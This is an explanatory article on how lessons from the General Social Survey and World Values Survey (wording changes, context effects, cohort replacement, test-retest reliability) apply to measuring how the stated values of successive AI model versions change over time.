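# Lessons from long-running social surveys for tracking the values of AI models over time

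## How surveys track values, and how AI models are asked the same questions

Social surveys estimate what a population thinks by asking a sample of its members a fixed set of questions. Repeating the questions years apart produces a trend series, and each round of interviewing is called a wave. Two of the best-known series on values are the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered a growing set of countries since 1981. The people who run these surveys have had to learn to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the answers caused by different questioning. Researchers now ask successive versions of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, questions about values, and they face the same problem when they report differences between versions.

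### Two long-running surveys

The sociologist James A. Davis founded the General Social Survey (GSS) when survey data were scarce and their owners guarded them. He proposed 25 background characteristics and 9 attitude items (questions with their answer options) on topics such as race relations, happiness and trust, according to *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020). He wanted the items to come from earlier national surveys so that the first wave could extend existing trends.

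The GSS is a repeated cross-section, meaning that interviewers visit a new representative sample of adults in each round. Only between 2006 and 2014 did it also run a panel, which returns to the same people. New samples suit the survey's aim of tracking the population, which changes as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. The survey ran almost every year until 1993 and has run every second year since, with larger samples. Its definition of the population also changed slightly in 2006, when the survey, previously limited to English speakers, added Spanish speakers.

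About half of the interview is a core that the GSS repeats word for word. According to Smith's *Repeated cross-sectional research*, roughly a third of this core is demographic and the rest covers attitudes and behaviour. The other half of the interview holds special-topic modules, modules that survey teams in other countries also use, and experiments. Until 1987 the GSS asked many core questions in only two years out of every three, which saved interview time but left gaps in the annual series. From 1988 it put these questions in every survey but asked them of only two of three subsamples. This removed the gaps and kept the number of answers over three years the same (two surveys of 1,500 people before, three groups of 1,000 after).

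The WVS has the wider aim of comparing values across countries as well as over time, and of studying how their stability or change affects social and political development. Its waves come about five years apart. Haerpfer and Kizilova argue in *The World's Largest Social Science Infrastructure and Academic Survey Research Program* that values do not change overnight, so a shorter gap would have little to detect. The first wave covered 13,586 respondents in 10 countries, and the sixth (2010–2014) covered 86,274 in 60. An eighth began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. However, only 15 countries took part in at least five of the first six waves, and most took part in two or three, so a WVS trend often rests on only two data points.

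Each WVS questionnaire repeats up to 65% of the questions from the previous one. The rest follow current events. According to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, the organisers keep questions that tapped something important and drop those that proved of little value. This is sensible for any single wave, but it leaves fewer questions that can be compared across several waves. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) looked for questions to test AI models and found 144 suitable opinion items in wave 7. Only 75 were common to waves 5, 6 and 7, and only 48 were common to waves 4 through 7.

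In wave 7, the World Values Survey required each national team to translate the master questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the country's population. Liu and colleagues report that teams from countries that had taken part before reuse the earlier translation for repeated items, to limit bias in comparisons over time. A new translation might well be better, but it would count as a different question when measuring change. The drawback of reusing translations is that a clumsy phrase from an early wave stays in the series.

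The standard WVS sample is a full probability sample, in which every adult resident has a known chance of selection, although poorer countries may use a cheaper design. The wave 7 target was an effective sample of 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people. The survey mode, or how questions are asked and answered, has been less constant. Haerpfer and Kizilova wrote in 2016 that interviews were to be face to face, with post or internet allowed only in special circumstances. In wave 7, respondents in the Netherlands filled in a web questionnaire, and those in the United States answered on the web or by telephone.

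### What a difference between two waves consists of

Survey researchers use the word instrument for everything that turns a respondent into a number: the wording, the answer options, their order, the mode, the coding of replies. A change in any part of it can move the result. The basic equation of trend measurement is therefore

**observed difference = real change + change in the instrument + sampling error**

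In symbols, let Y be the published figure at a wave, V the population's true position, I the amount by which the instrument pushes the figure up or down, and e the accident of who happened to be in the sample. Then

Y₂ − Y₁ = (V₂ − V₁) + (I₂ − I₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

This is a simplification, because an instrument can push one group's answers further than another's, but it is enough to show the difficulty.

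In a hypothetical survey, interviewers at the door ask 1,500 people whether a company must always tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and 40% agree strongly. Five years later, 1,500 other people answer the same question on a web page, and 50% agree strongly. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise. Opinion may have moved by ten points, with no effect from the web page. Opinion may instead have stayed the same, with people ticking "strongly agree" on a screen more readily than they say it to a stranger. Or opinion may have moved by fifteen points while the web page lowered the result by five. All three explanations fit the figures exactly, because the survey measures only the combined effect of the change in opinion and the switch to the web.

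More respondents would not help, since a larger sample shrinks only the error term. A third wave on the web would not help either. A result of 51% would show that little had changed since the second wave, but would leave the original ten-point difference unexplained. The researcher has to either keep the instrument the same, so that I₂ − I₁ is zero by design (the first of two laws that Smith drew from his work on the GSS), or measure the new instrument's effect separately.

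Error from random variation in an AI model's answers is easy to reduce, because a researcher can ask the same question ten thousand times in an afternoon. With that many answers, a difference of two points between versions will be statistically significant. A significance test can't show how much of that difference comes from a change in the model and how much comes from the survey instrument.

### Putting value questions to a model

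The exact version of the model matters because developers often change a model while keeping its product name. Careful researchers therefore test a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version that they can query again for as long as the developer keeps it available. Liu and colleagues list gpt-4-0613 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 among their models, where the last four digits give the month and day of the version. They list GPT-5 only as gpt-5, so a reader repeating that measurement could not be sure of testing the same version.

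The system prompt is standing text that the model receives before the user's question, usually to set a role or a task. A chat product has a system prompt that its developer wrote and can change at any time. A researcher using the model's programming interface can write one or leave it out. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the same system prompt for all four of its models in every condition, which is like giving all interviewers the same script.

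Sampling temperature governs how much chance enters the answer. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each possible next token i it computes a score zᵢ. The probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose a model at T = 1 answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%. At T = 0.5 the same model, with the same scores, answers "agree" 69% of the time. As T approaches zero the figure goes to 100%. A research group that lowered the temperature between two waves would see support rise by nine points, or by forty, in a model that had not changed at all.

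Testing at temperature zero in every wave avoids this but records only the model's most likely answer. Human survey data show how much such a record can miss. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same survey question in the same country at two dates. Where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of comparisons. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. A model's answer probabilities can likewise shift a lot without changing its top answer, and a drop from 51% to 49% on a two-option item is enough to reverse it.

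Most studies of model values start from multiple-choice survey items, often taken straight from the WVS. Researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels, if the developer exposes them, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Single prompts had given unstable results, so Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, built a more elaborate version of the first approach. She turned each WVS item into a set of paraphrased prompts, scored a list of prepared answers under each paraphrase, converted the scores into a probability distribution, averaged over the paraphrases, and then corrected for the model's general leaning towards some answers. She then placed two sizes of PaLM, an older Google model, on the WVS map of world cultures using single prompts, prompt sets, and prompt sets with the correction. Each model therefore has three positions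 on the map, which differ only in the method used.

Multiple-choice testing also requires a rule for replies that fit no option. In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, interviewers were told not to read "don't know" aloud and to record it only if the respondent volunteered it. The answer then stayed in the data under its own code. Daryani and colleagues discarded empty replies, malformed replies and refusals, and asked again. That is reasonable for getting an estimate from the model, but in a trend series of the model's own values it would hide changes in how often the model declines to answer. If a newer version declined to answer half of the questions about abortion, that would be a change even if its remaining answers stayed the same.

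**Open answers** are closer to how people use these systems. The model writes a paragraph in reply to a dilemma or a request for advice, and a grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores the text against written criteria. This avoids forcing a choice that the model would not otherwise make, but scores then depend on the grader as well as the model. If a reply sets out both sides of a question and leans slightly to one, one grader may give it a 3 out of 5 and its successor a 4, and the difference will look like a change in the model being tested.

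With **forced choices between outcomes**, the researcher draws up a list of possible states of the world, presents them two at a time, and asks which the model prefers. Each pair should appear in both orders, since models often favour an option for its position. The next step is to look for one number per outcome, its utility u, such that the differences between the numbers reproduce the frequencies of choice. A common formula is

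P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the model picks A half the time, A and B have equal utility. If it picks A 73% of the time, A's utility is higher by 1, and at 88% it is higher by 2. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities will fit its choices well, so the fit helps show whether the model has a stable ordering to measure. The WVS has a similar item, in which respondents pick the two most important of four national goals.

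Utilities from different waves are comparable only if every wave uses the same outcomes and the same settings. Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers often set the average utility to zero, and in that case adding a few very attractive outcomes in the next wave lowers the utility of every old outcome, even though no choice between old outcomes has changed. The unit of the scale depends on the settings. If the model answers with a single token, for example, halving the temperature doubles every difference between utilities.

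### A model's own answers and its imitation of people's

Researchers can use the same WVS item in two different kinds of study. They can ask a model whether abortion is justifiable and record its own answer, which here means only the answer it gives when nobody has assigned it a role and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. They can also ask the model what share of Canadians would call abortion justifiable, which tests its knowledge against the survey results.

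The study by Daryani and colleagues is a clear case of the second kind. They named a country, or a country and a year, and asked four models what percentage of people would choose each option. The models placed countries near their recent surveyed positions but lagged by several years. Saha and colleagues asked for predictions for an older and a newer year. In 80–87% of the pairs where opinion had moved, both predictions were closer to one year's survey result than to the other's. Both studies measure what models know about social change, so a later version could do much better on both tests without changing the answers it gives for itself.

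Some designs fall between the two, which causes confusion. In their basic condition, Liu and colleagues named no country, asked for percentages across the answer options, and treated the result as the model's opinion. A single respondent does not usually hold an opinion that is 31% one thing and 4% another, so such figures are more naturally read as a guess about how a group would answer. The method came from work on imitation, and Liu and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that stated percentages outperformed both repeated sampling and token probabilities. Daryani and colleagues add that repeated sampling suits their purpose poorly, because variation across a model's replies need not represent variation in a population. That objection does not apply to studies of a model's own answers, because the variation across replies is part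 of what the researcher wants to know.

The usual score for imitation is also a poor measure of change. For each item, Liu and colleagues compute 1 − WD/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match. If everyone in a country picks the middle of a five-point scale, a model that always answers 2 scores 0.75, and so does a later version that always answers 4, even though it has moved to the other side of the question. A trend series of model values has to record the answers themselves, because they cannot be recovered from their distance to a human population. That distance can be calculated later.

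Survey terms can be used for this kind of testing if the user remembers that some of them fit only loosely. "Respondent" fits least well, since it is an open question whether a model snapshot is more like a person, a sample or a whole population.

| Survey term | Nearest counterpart in model testing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A model snapshot | It can answer the same item thousands of times with no memory of having done so |
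| Wave | One round of testing | The timing tends to follow the developers' releases, not a calendar |
| Mode (door, telephone, web, post) | The route to the model (chat product or programming interface) and the form of reply (option label or free text) | A chat product may add a system prompt that the researcher cannot see |
| Interviewer | The test script, with its system prompt and sampling settings | A script has no tone of voice, but a small edit to it reaches every answer at once |
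| Coder, who sorts replies into categories | The answer parser or the grader | A grader may itself be an AI model that its developer later changes or withdraws |

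## What counts as the respondent when one model replaces another

A population's answers can change because people change their minds or because younger generations with different views replace older ones. A repeated cross-section such as the GSS records the combined effect, so a rise in support from 50% to 60% does not by itself show that anyone changed their mind. The same ambiguity arises when a newer AI model answers differently from an older one, because it isn't obvious whether the newer model is the old respondent with new opinions or a new respondent.

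### Changed minds and new generations

In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis separated conversion from replacement for 42 GSS items that have a liberal and a conservative side. He grouped the 1972–1989 surveys into four periods about five years apart and sorted respondents into five-year birth cohorts. People aged 20–24 in one period belong to the same cohort as people aged 25–29 in the next, so he could follow each cohort through successive samples. He called change within cohorts conversion, subtracted it from the total change, and attributed the remainder to replacement.

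Davis expressed the results in Yule's Q, a measure of association that runs from −1 to +1. As a rule of thumb, Q is twice the difference in percentage points. Between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, the share of Americans who would let an admitted communist make a speech rose from 56% to 61%, a Q of +0.11. Replacement contributed +0.14 and conversion −0.03, so the country became more tolerant even though the people already in it became, if anything, slightly less tolerant.

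Across the 39 items with data for the whole period, replacement averaged +0.124 and conversion −0.054, or roughly six percentage points in the liberal direction and three in the conservative direction over fifteen years. (Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* gives the replacement figure as 13 percentage points, apparently by mistaking Q for a percentage.) Replacement was also much steadier. An item with a large replacement effect in one interval usually had a large one in the next, whereas conversion often reversed direction. But conversion was sometimes large. Within cohorts, views on race became much more liberal and views on crime much more conservative.

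Following cohorts shows only net change, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. Counting the individuals who move requires a panel, and even a panel can mislead. Someone who answers no, then yes, then yes may have changed their mind or given a stray answer in the first wave. Kiley's *Nobody (really) changes* examines one item, on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason. Of 2,297 people who answered in three waves, 424 changed their answer between the first two. If every one of those changes was a temporary departure from a settled view, the departure would fall in the first wave as often as in the second, and about 212 of the 424 would repeat their second answer in the third wave. In fact, 227 did. The excess of 15 people is less than 1% of the sample, and chance could easily produce it.

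Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, extended this reasoning to 183 GSS items with the equation

expected answer at wave 3 = α + φβ × (answer at wave 2) + (1 − φ)β × (answer at wave 1)

β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the more recent answer's share of that predictive weight. If people hold settled views and depart from them only temporarily, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the more recent answer is the better guide and φ rises towards 1. For about 40% of the items, the data gave no reason to prefer a value other than 0.5. For most items, fewer than 1% of people appeared to make a lasting change over two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%.

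All six items on gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting individual change in years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of that change to cohort replacement. Similar trends can therefore come from individuals changing their minds or mostly from generational turnover.

Their method cannot detect a shift in which everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs it and φ is unaffected. This limitation matters for AI models. The panels also lasted only four years each. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), a study of six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. It is therefore safer to conclude that lasting change is rare over a few years of adult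 life than that it is rare over a lifetime.

### Three readings of a new version

Saying that a model "has become more cautious" treats the new version as the same person at a later date. The new version could also be treated as a new cohort, formed on more recent text, or as a different person from the same family, with the same developer and much the same training as its predecessor but a separate history. The right choice depends on how the developer made the new version.

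Developers usually build a model in two stages. They pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then shape how it answers with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. The case for treating a new model as the same respondent is strongest when it was made by fine-tuning the previous release. The new version starts from the old one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so whatever the extra training doesn't change carries over, including odd answers to particular questions. Even so, human panels are a poor guide to how much change to expect. Adults rarely change their answers permanently within two years, while a developer can deliberately change a model's answers and release the new version within weeks.

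A developer can also return to the original base model and fine-tune it again. The two releases then share a base model, but neither descends from the other, so they are more like twins raised in different homes. A difference between their views shows how the two rounds of fine-tuning differed, not that one model changed its views.

A newly pretrained model sold under an old name is the hardest replacement to count as the same respondent. The GSS item on confidence in the executive branch of the federal government kept its wording when the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Kiley and Vaisey found a φ of 0.95 in the panel where the change fell between the first two waves, compared with 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely under Obama. People had not necessarily revised their views, because the same words now referred to a different administration. A product name can also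 stay the same while coming to refer to a different model, but then the change is in who answers the question, not in what the question is about.

The new-cohort reading suits this case better, since pretraining happens before release and a fixed snapshot then keeps its weights. But model replacement differs from human cohort replacement in two ways. First, human replacement is gradual, which is one reason opinion trends tend to be slow. Only about a tenth of the respondents in Davis's late-1980s sample belonged to the youngest five-year group, and Smith reports that GSS series with a linear trend moved by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year. A developer, by contrast, can replace a model for all its users in one day. Second, a birth cohort contains millions of people, so the accidents of individual lives largely average out, but nothing averages out the accidents in the single course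 of training that produces a new model.

For that reason, the family reading is the most cautious default for newly pretrained models. It supports the claim that version 5 agrees with an item more often than version 4 did, but not that anything changed its mind. It also leaves open whether another model trained on the same plan would have differed from version 4 in the same way.

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. One model at two settings is still one respondent under every reading, because the weights are identical. The setting is part of the instrument, like the time an interviewer gives people to think, so it has to stay the same from wave to wave. If the developer changes the default, users will get different answers, which is worth recording as a change in the product's configuration.

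Where developers do not disclose how successive versions are related, the Kiley–Vaisey equation could provide a rough test. The test needs three versions that have answered the same long list of items, and it treats the items, rather than people, as the cases. If each version was fine-tuned from the one before, version 2's answers should predict version 3's better than version 1's do, and φ should be well above 0.5. If all three were fine-tuned separately from one base model, versions 1 and 2 should predict version 3 about equally well. In that case, the base model corresponds to a person's settled disposition, and each release is a departure from it. The test would miss a uniform shift on every item, and if two versions had similar fine-tuning data, one could wrongly appear to have been fine-tuned from the other.

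Davis's method carries over more directly if the researcher wants to track the answers users receive. Suppose that an old snapshot endorses a statement 70% of the time and a new one 50%, and that the new snapshot comes to handle 60% of conversations by the end of a year. Users then see the statement endorsed 58% of the time on average (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50), down from 70%. The whole twelve-point fall comes from replacement, and conversion is zero because neither snapshot changed. Conversion can appear only if a product changes while its label stays the same, for instance through a new system prompt. This calculation needs usage figures for each version, which outside researchers seldom have.

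### Test-retest reliability

All of these comparisons assume that an answer means something when the respondent gives it. Survey researchers check this by measuring test-retest reliability. They ask the same people the same question twice and see how closely the two sets of answers agree. Formally, reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people rather than from error. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, give the example of a person whose honest answer about the ideal number of children is "five or six". If pressed for one number, the person might say five today and six next month without having changed their mind.

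With two waves, there is no way to tell this kind of error from real change, because both lower the agreement between them. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third wave can separate the two under certain assumptions. Let R be the reliability of the item, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stability of people's true positions between neighbouring waves, where 1 means that nobody's position relative to others changed. The observed correlations between waves are then

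r₁₂ = R × s₁₂  r₂₃ = R × s₂₃  r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Error weakens each correlation once, however far apart the waves are, while true change builds up with time. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves

R = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Dividing r₁₂ by R then gives the stability between the first two waves. Suppose the correlations between neighbouring waves are both 0.60. If the correlation between the first and third waves is also 0.60, reliability is 0.60 and stability is 1, so people answered inconsistently but their views did not change. If it is 0.36, reliability is 1 and stability is 0.60, so people answered without error and their views changed. If it is 0.50, reliability is 0.72 and stability is 0.83.

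*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the model to 265 items in the panel that ran from 2006 to 2010. Average reliability was 0.88 for questions about facts, 0.69 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes, so about a third of the variation in a typical attitude item was error. Reliability also varied widely by topic, averaging 0.80 for items on sex and sexuality but only 0.52 for racial beliefs. Using more panels and additional models, Hout and Hastings (2016) found that 21% of 293 items had reliabilities above 0.85 and 15 items had reliabilities below 0.40. Most of those 15 were about discrimination and racial stereotypes.

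The formula assumes that reliability is the same in every wave and that the first wave affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession of 2007–2009 violated the second assumption for employment, since people who had worked in 2006 and lost their jobs by 2008 were probably more likely than others to be working again in 2010. For confidence in the executive branch, the formula gave a reliability of 10, although the maximum possible value is 1. This is probably because the president changed before the last wave, which would have left both correlations with that wave close to zero, and a ratio of two such numbers can take almost any value.

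Errors must also be random. A respondent who conceals owning a gun will probably conceal it again, and the two false answers will agree. Smith and Stephenson therefore object to defining reliability as consistency.

### Asking the same model again

A fixed model snapshot removes one of these difficulties, but not the problem of repeated error. Its weights do not change when a question is repeated, and it has no memory of the first time unless the researcher supplies one, so there can be no true change between repetitions. Any disagreement between them is random variation in its answers, and two rounds are enough to reveal it.

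Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each question ten times. One set was a psychological questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people, where the model rated how similar it was to each person on a six-point scale. The other set contained 1,613 scenarios that each pitted two values against each other. The flip rate in the table is the share of questions on which the model's answer changed at least once in the ten repetitions.

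| Model | Flip rate, 40 portraits (six options) | Flip rate, choice of action in scenarios (two options) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B was the least consistent model on the portraits and the most consistent on the scenarios, so consistency here isn't a general trait of a model. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of answer options explains much of the gap. The flip rate is also a severe measure. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time will flip on about 40% of questions in ten repetitions, and on nearly all of them in a hundred. Publishing the share of answers each option received would allow fairer comparisons. The models tested date from 2024 and have seven to nine billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

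Mistral-7B's results show why repeating a prompt is not enough to measure a model's values. The model never changed its answer to a portrait when the prompt stayed the same. But when Du and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, added spelling mistakes or changed how the options were presented, it kept its original answer in only 20.5% of cases, little better than the 17% expected from random choice among six options. Llama-3-8B tended to pick whichever of a scenario's two options came second, so when the researchers swapped the content of the options, it kept its original choice of action only 36% of the time. A habit like this can produce steady answers over many repetitions without revealing anything about values, much as a person can repeat the same false answer.

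### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand respondents

It is wrong to calculate the margin of error for a thousand answers from one model as if a thousand people had replied, because the answers all come from the same few prompts. A researcher who wants to know how strongly a model favours personal freedom over authority has to choose those prompts from the many that could have served. Different prompts would have given a somewhat different average, and repeating the chosen ones does not reduce that uncertainty.

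The two sources of error can be written as separate variance components. Suppose that a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100. Let σ_P be the standard deviation of the prompts' true averages (the average each would reach after endless repetition), and let σ_A be the standard deviation of repeated answers to one prompt. With n prompts, each asked m times, the variance of the overall average is

σ_P²/n + σ_A²/(n × m)

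Only the second term contains m. In an invented example, σ_P is 15 points and σ_A, the random variation in the answers, is 40 points.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

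Treating the thousand answers in the invented example as separate respondents gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is correct only if every answer comes from a different prompt. With ten prompts, the true standard error is more than three times as large, and collecting nine thousand more answers to those prompts lowers it by about a tenth of a point. The thousand answers are worth about 76 independent ones. Survey researchers make the same correction when interviewers work in a limited number of neighbourhoods, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The loss is modest for the GSS, whose samples Davis treated as worth about two thirds of their nominal size.

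Using the same prompts in both waves helps because some of their effects cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. If each of the ten prompts shifted the old and new versions' scores by the same amount, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points, and a six-point rise would be clear evidence of a difference. If the prompts' effects on the two versions correlated at only 0.6, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the choice of prompts could easily explain the rise. With ten new prompts in the second wave, it would be 6.9 points. The 1.8-point figure is also correct for a claim about only those ten prompts, but a headline about a model's attitude to freedom is a wider claim.

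If a developer trained two models on the same plan with different random starting points, their answers would probably differ somewhat, so a difference of that size between versions 4 and 5 would not show a trend. With only one model per version, adding prompts or repetitions can't measure this variation. Developers could estimate it by repeating at least the fine-tuning stage and asking each resulting model the same questions. Outside researchers usually can't, so two versions give them a sample of only two for any claim about where a developer's models are heading.

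## Keeping the question and its surroundings fixed

More prompts and more answers make each wave more precise, but they don't make waves comparable if the questions differed. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005) states this as its First Law: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." The law covers the whole instrument, including the instructions to interviewers. Smith added a Second Law for cases where an unchanged question stops measuring the same thing, but he expected the First Law to be enough in the vast majority of cases.

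### How questions change by accident

Keeping a survey the same is difficult because it has many parts and many people work on it. Smith describes a country whose survey staff copied a list of items from A4 paper onto the shorter American format, which cut the last item from the survey. The GSS made a subtler mistake when it borrowed a list of organisations from a 1967 study of political participation. The book on that study listed church-affiliated groups, but the original interviewers had never asked about them. The researchers had created the category afterwards from replies under "other". When GSS interviewers read the category aloud, many more people mentioned such groups.

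Coders can also create an apparent trend. Replies to an open question in Detroit appeared to have shifted greatly between 1955 and 1971, but the differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 replies. Some changes in wording are deliberate, because questionnaire writers like to improve their questions. Between 1936 and 1972, American pollsters asked ten times whether people would vote for a woman for president, using five different wordings.

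The General Social Survey has tried harder than most surveys to avoid this. Yet Appendix N of its codebook, *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format*, runs to 18 pages. Many of the changes look harmless. In 1976 the survey added "please" to the question about brothers and sisters, and in three surveys of the 1970s the item on gun permits had "get" instead of "obtain". Others are harder to dismiss. In 1982 and 1983, three items about admitted communists had "would" where other years had "should". One of the three is the item on letting a communist make a speech, whose trend Davis split into conversion and replacement.

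Some entries in the appendix concern things that don't appear in the question itself. The GSS asks people to rate groups such as Catholics or liberals on a thermometer from 0 to 100 degrees. It deleted an instruction to interviewers after 1987, and the number of ratings at exactly 50 degrees apparently jumped in 1988. In 2004 it added "never" to the printed answer codes for how often people pray, and more people were then counted as never praying. There had also been an excess of "nevers" in 1983, although the wording, interviewer specifications and coding instructions were the same as in later years. The suspected cause is a difference in interviewer training or an unusually careful coding supervisor. The appendix rarely gives the size of an effect, so most of its entries show only that the instrument changed, and the trend may still be sound.

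### The missing "should"

Figures are available for one error, in the GSS question on same-sex marriage. Appendix N doesn't list it, even in an edition with notes on the 2018 survey. In 1988 and 2004, the GSS asked people whether they agreed that homosexual couples "should have the right to marry one another". From 2006 to 2018 the questionnaire left out "should", so it asked whether they agreed that such couples "have the right" to marry, but the documentation still showed the original wording. Jeremy Freese, a principal investigator of the GSS, discovered the omission in 2020.

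Rosenfeld (2023) re-examined the series in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* because his own research depended on it. Dropping "should" turned an item about what the law ought to be into something closer to a question about what the law is. This mattered most after the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges* gave same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States. From then on, someone who opposed same-sex marriage could truthfully agree with the shortened statement.

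Rosenfeld calculated that approval rose by 1.88 percentage points a year, using data to 2018 with both wordings mixed together, which made it the fastest-changing attitude in the GSS. With only the original wording and data to 2022, the figure is 1.67. Agreement with the shortened version alone rose by 2.68 points a year, probably because the law was changing even faster than opinion about it. The main finding still holds, since the average across 504 GSS attitudes is 0.34 points a year and no other attitude came close to the total rise.

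The drop from 1.88 to 1.67 reflects both the missing word and the different years in which the two estimates end. The total rise is almost the same in both, at 56.4 points by 2018 and 55.7 points by 2022, but the corrected estimate spreads it over four more years. The corrected series also has no readings between 2004 and 2021, the period in which the law changed, because only the surveys of 1988, 2004, 2021 and 2022 used the original wording.

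The GSS restored "should" in 2021, and approval fell from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4%. Restoring the word could explain a fall of that size, but the pandemic had also forced the survey to switch from mostly face-to-face interviews to web and telephone. Rosenfeld had found elsewhere that this switch could have large effects even on items the GSS considered least affected. Opinion may also have moved. Because the wording and the interview method changed in the same wave, we can't tell how much of the 3.2-point fall came from each. A split ballot, which gives random parts of one sample different versions of a question, would have isolated the effect of the word.

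### When the previous question changes the answer

Changing what comes before a survey question can change how people answer it, even if its wording stays the same. Survey researchers call this a context effect. Between 1984 and 1985, the share of Americans who told the GSS that they were "very happy" fell from 34.7% to 28.6%. Among married people, the share with a very happy marriage fell from 65.6% to 56.5%. No other GSS variables changed as much between those two surveys, though the wording of both questions stayed the same.

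Smith (1985), in *Unhappiness on the 1985 GSS*, traced the fall to the removal of five items. From 1973 to 1984, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their community, hobbies, family, friends and health, then about their marriage, and then about happiness in general. The 1985 survey dropped the five satisfaction items to make room for questions on social networks. The marriage question now came right after one about whether life was exciting, routine or dull.

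Two checks on existing data also suggested that the missing satisfaction items caused the 1985 fall in happiness. Changes in how many people were married and in how their finances were going had accounted for every significant movement in happiness since 1973, but they explained none of the 1985 fall. More people were satisfied with their finances than were very happy in only two years, 1972 and 1985, and the five items were absent in both. Smith then ran an experiment in 1986. Of the half of the sample who answered the satisfaction items before the happiness question, 34.6% said they were very happy, compared with 30.0% of the half who answered them afterwards. This difference of 4.6 points is close to the 4.4 points by which 1985 had fallen short of the previous three surveys. It is only just statistically significant, and a similar difference for marital happiness was not significant,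 so part of the fall in marital happiness may have been real.

The damage still affected research in 2016, when Hout's *Money and Morale*, a study of forty years of American happiness, discarded all of the 1985 data and some from 1980, 1986 and 1987 because the question had come in a different context. Hout also says that the general happiness question usually came before the marital one, but Appendix N of the GSS codebook lists the marital question first in nearly every survey. Since a principal investigator of the GSS and its codebook give different orders for two of the survey's best-known questions, order needs to be recorded as carefully as wording.

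Asking an item on its own can change the answers, just as moving it can. One GSS item asks how often people have felt close to "a powerful, spiritual force that seemed to lift you out of yourself". It came from a set of five items on paranormal experiences, but in 1983 the GSS asked it alone, and the answers differed notably from earlier ones. When the GSS restored all five items in 1984, the answers returned to about their earlier level. The General Social Survey therefore compares only the years with the full set.

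These cases came to light because somebody noticed an odd result, but Smith (1988) searched for others systematically in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*. That year, the GSS introduced three random subsamples, called ballots, which received overlapping sets of questions. Many items therefore followed different questions on different ballots, so a difference in answers between ballots could reveal a context effect.

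| | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared across ballots | 502 | 442 |
| Differences expected by chance at the 5% level | about 25 | about 22 |
| Significant before adjusting for the sample design | 45 (9.0%) | 36 (8.1%) |
| Significant after adjusting | 14 (2.8%) | 14 (3.2%) |

After the adjustment for the similarity of neighbours, fewer results were significant than chance alone would be expected to produce, so the totals don't prove that any context effect exists. However, in 1988, 13 of the 358 items whose context varied between ballots remained significant, compared with one of the 144 items with much the same context on every ballot.

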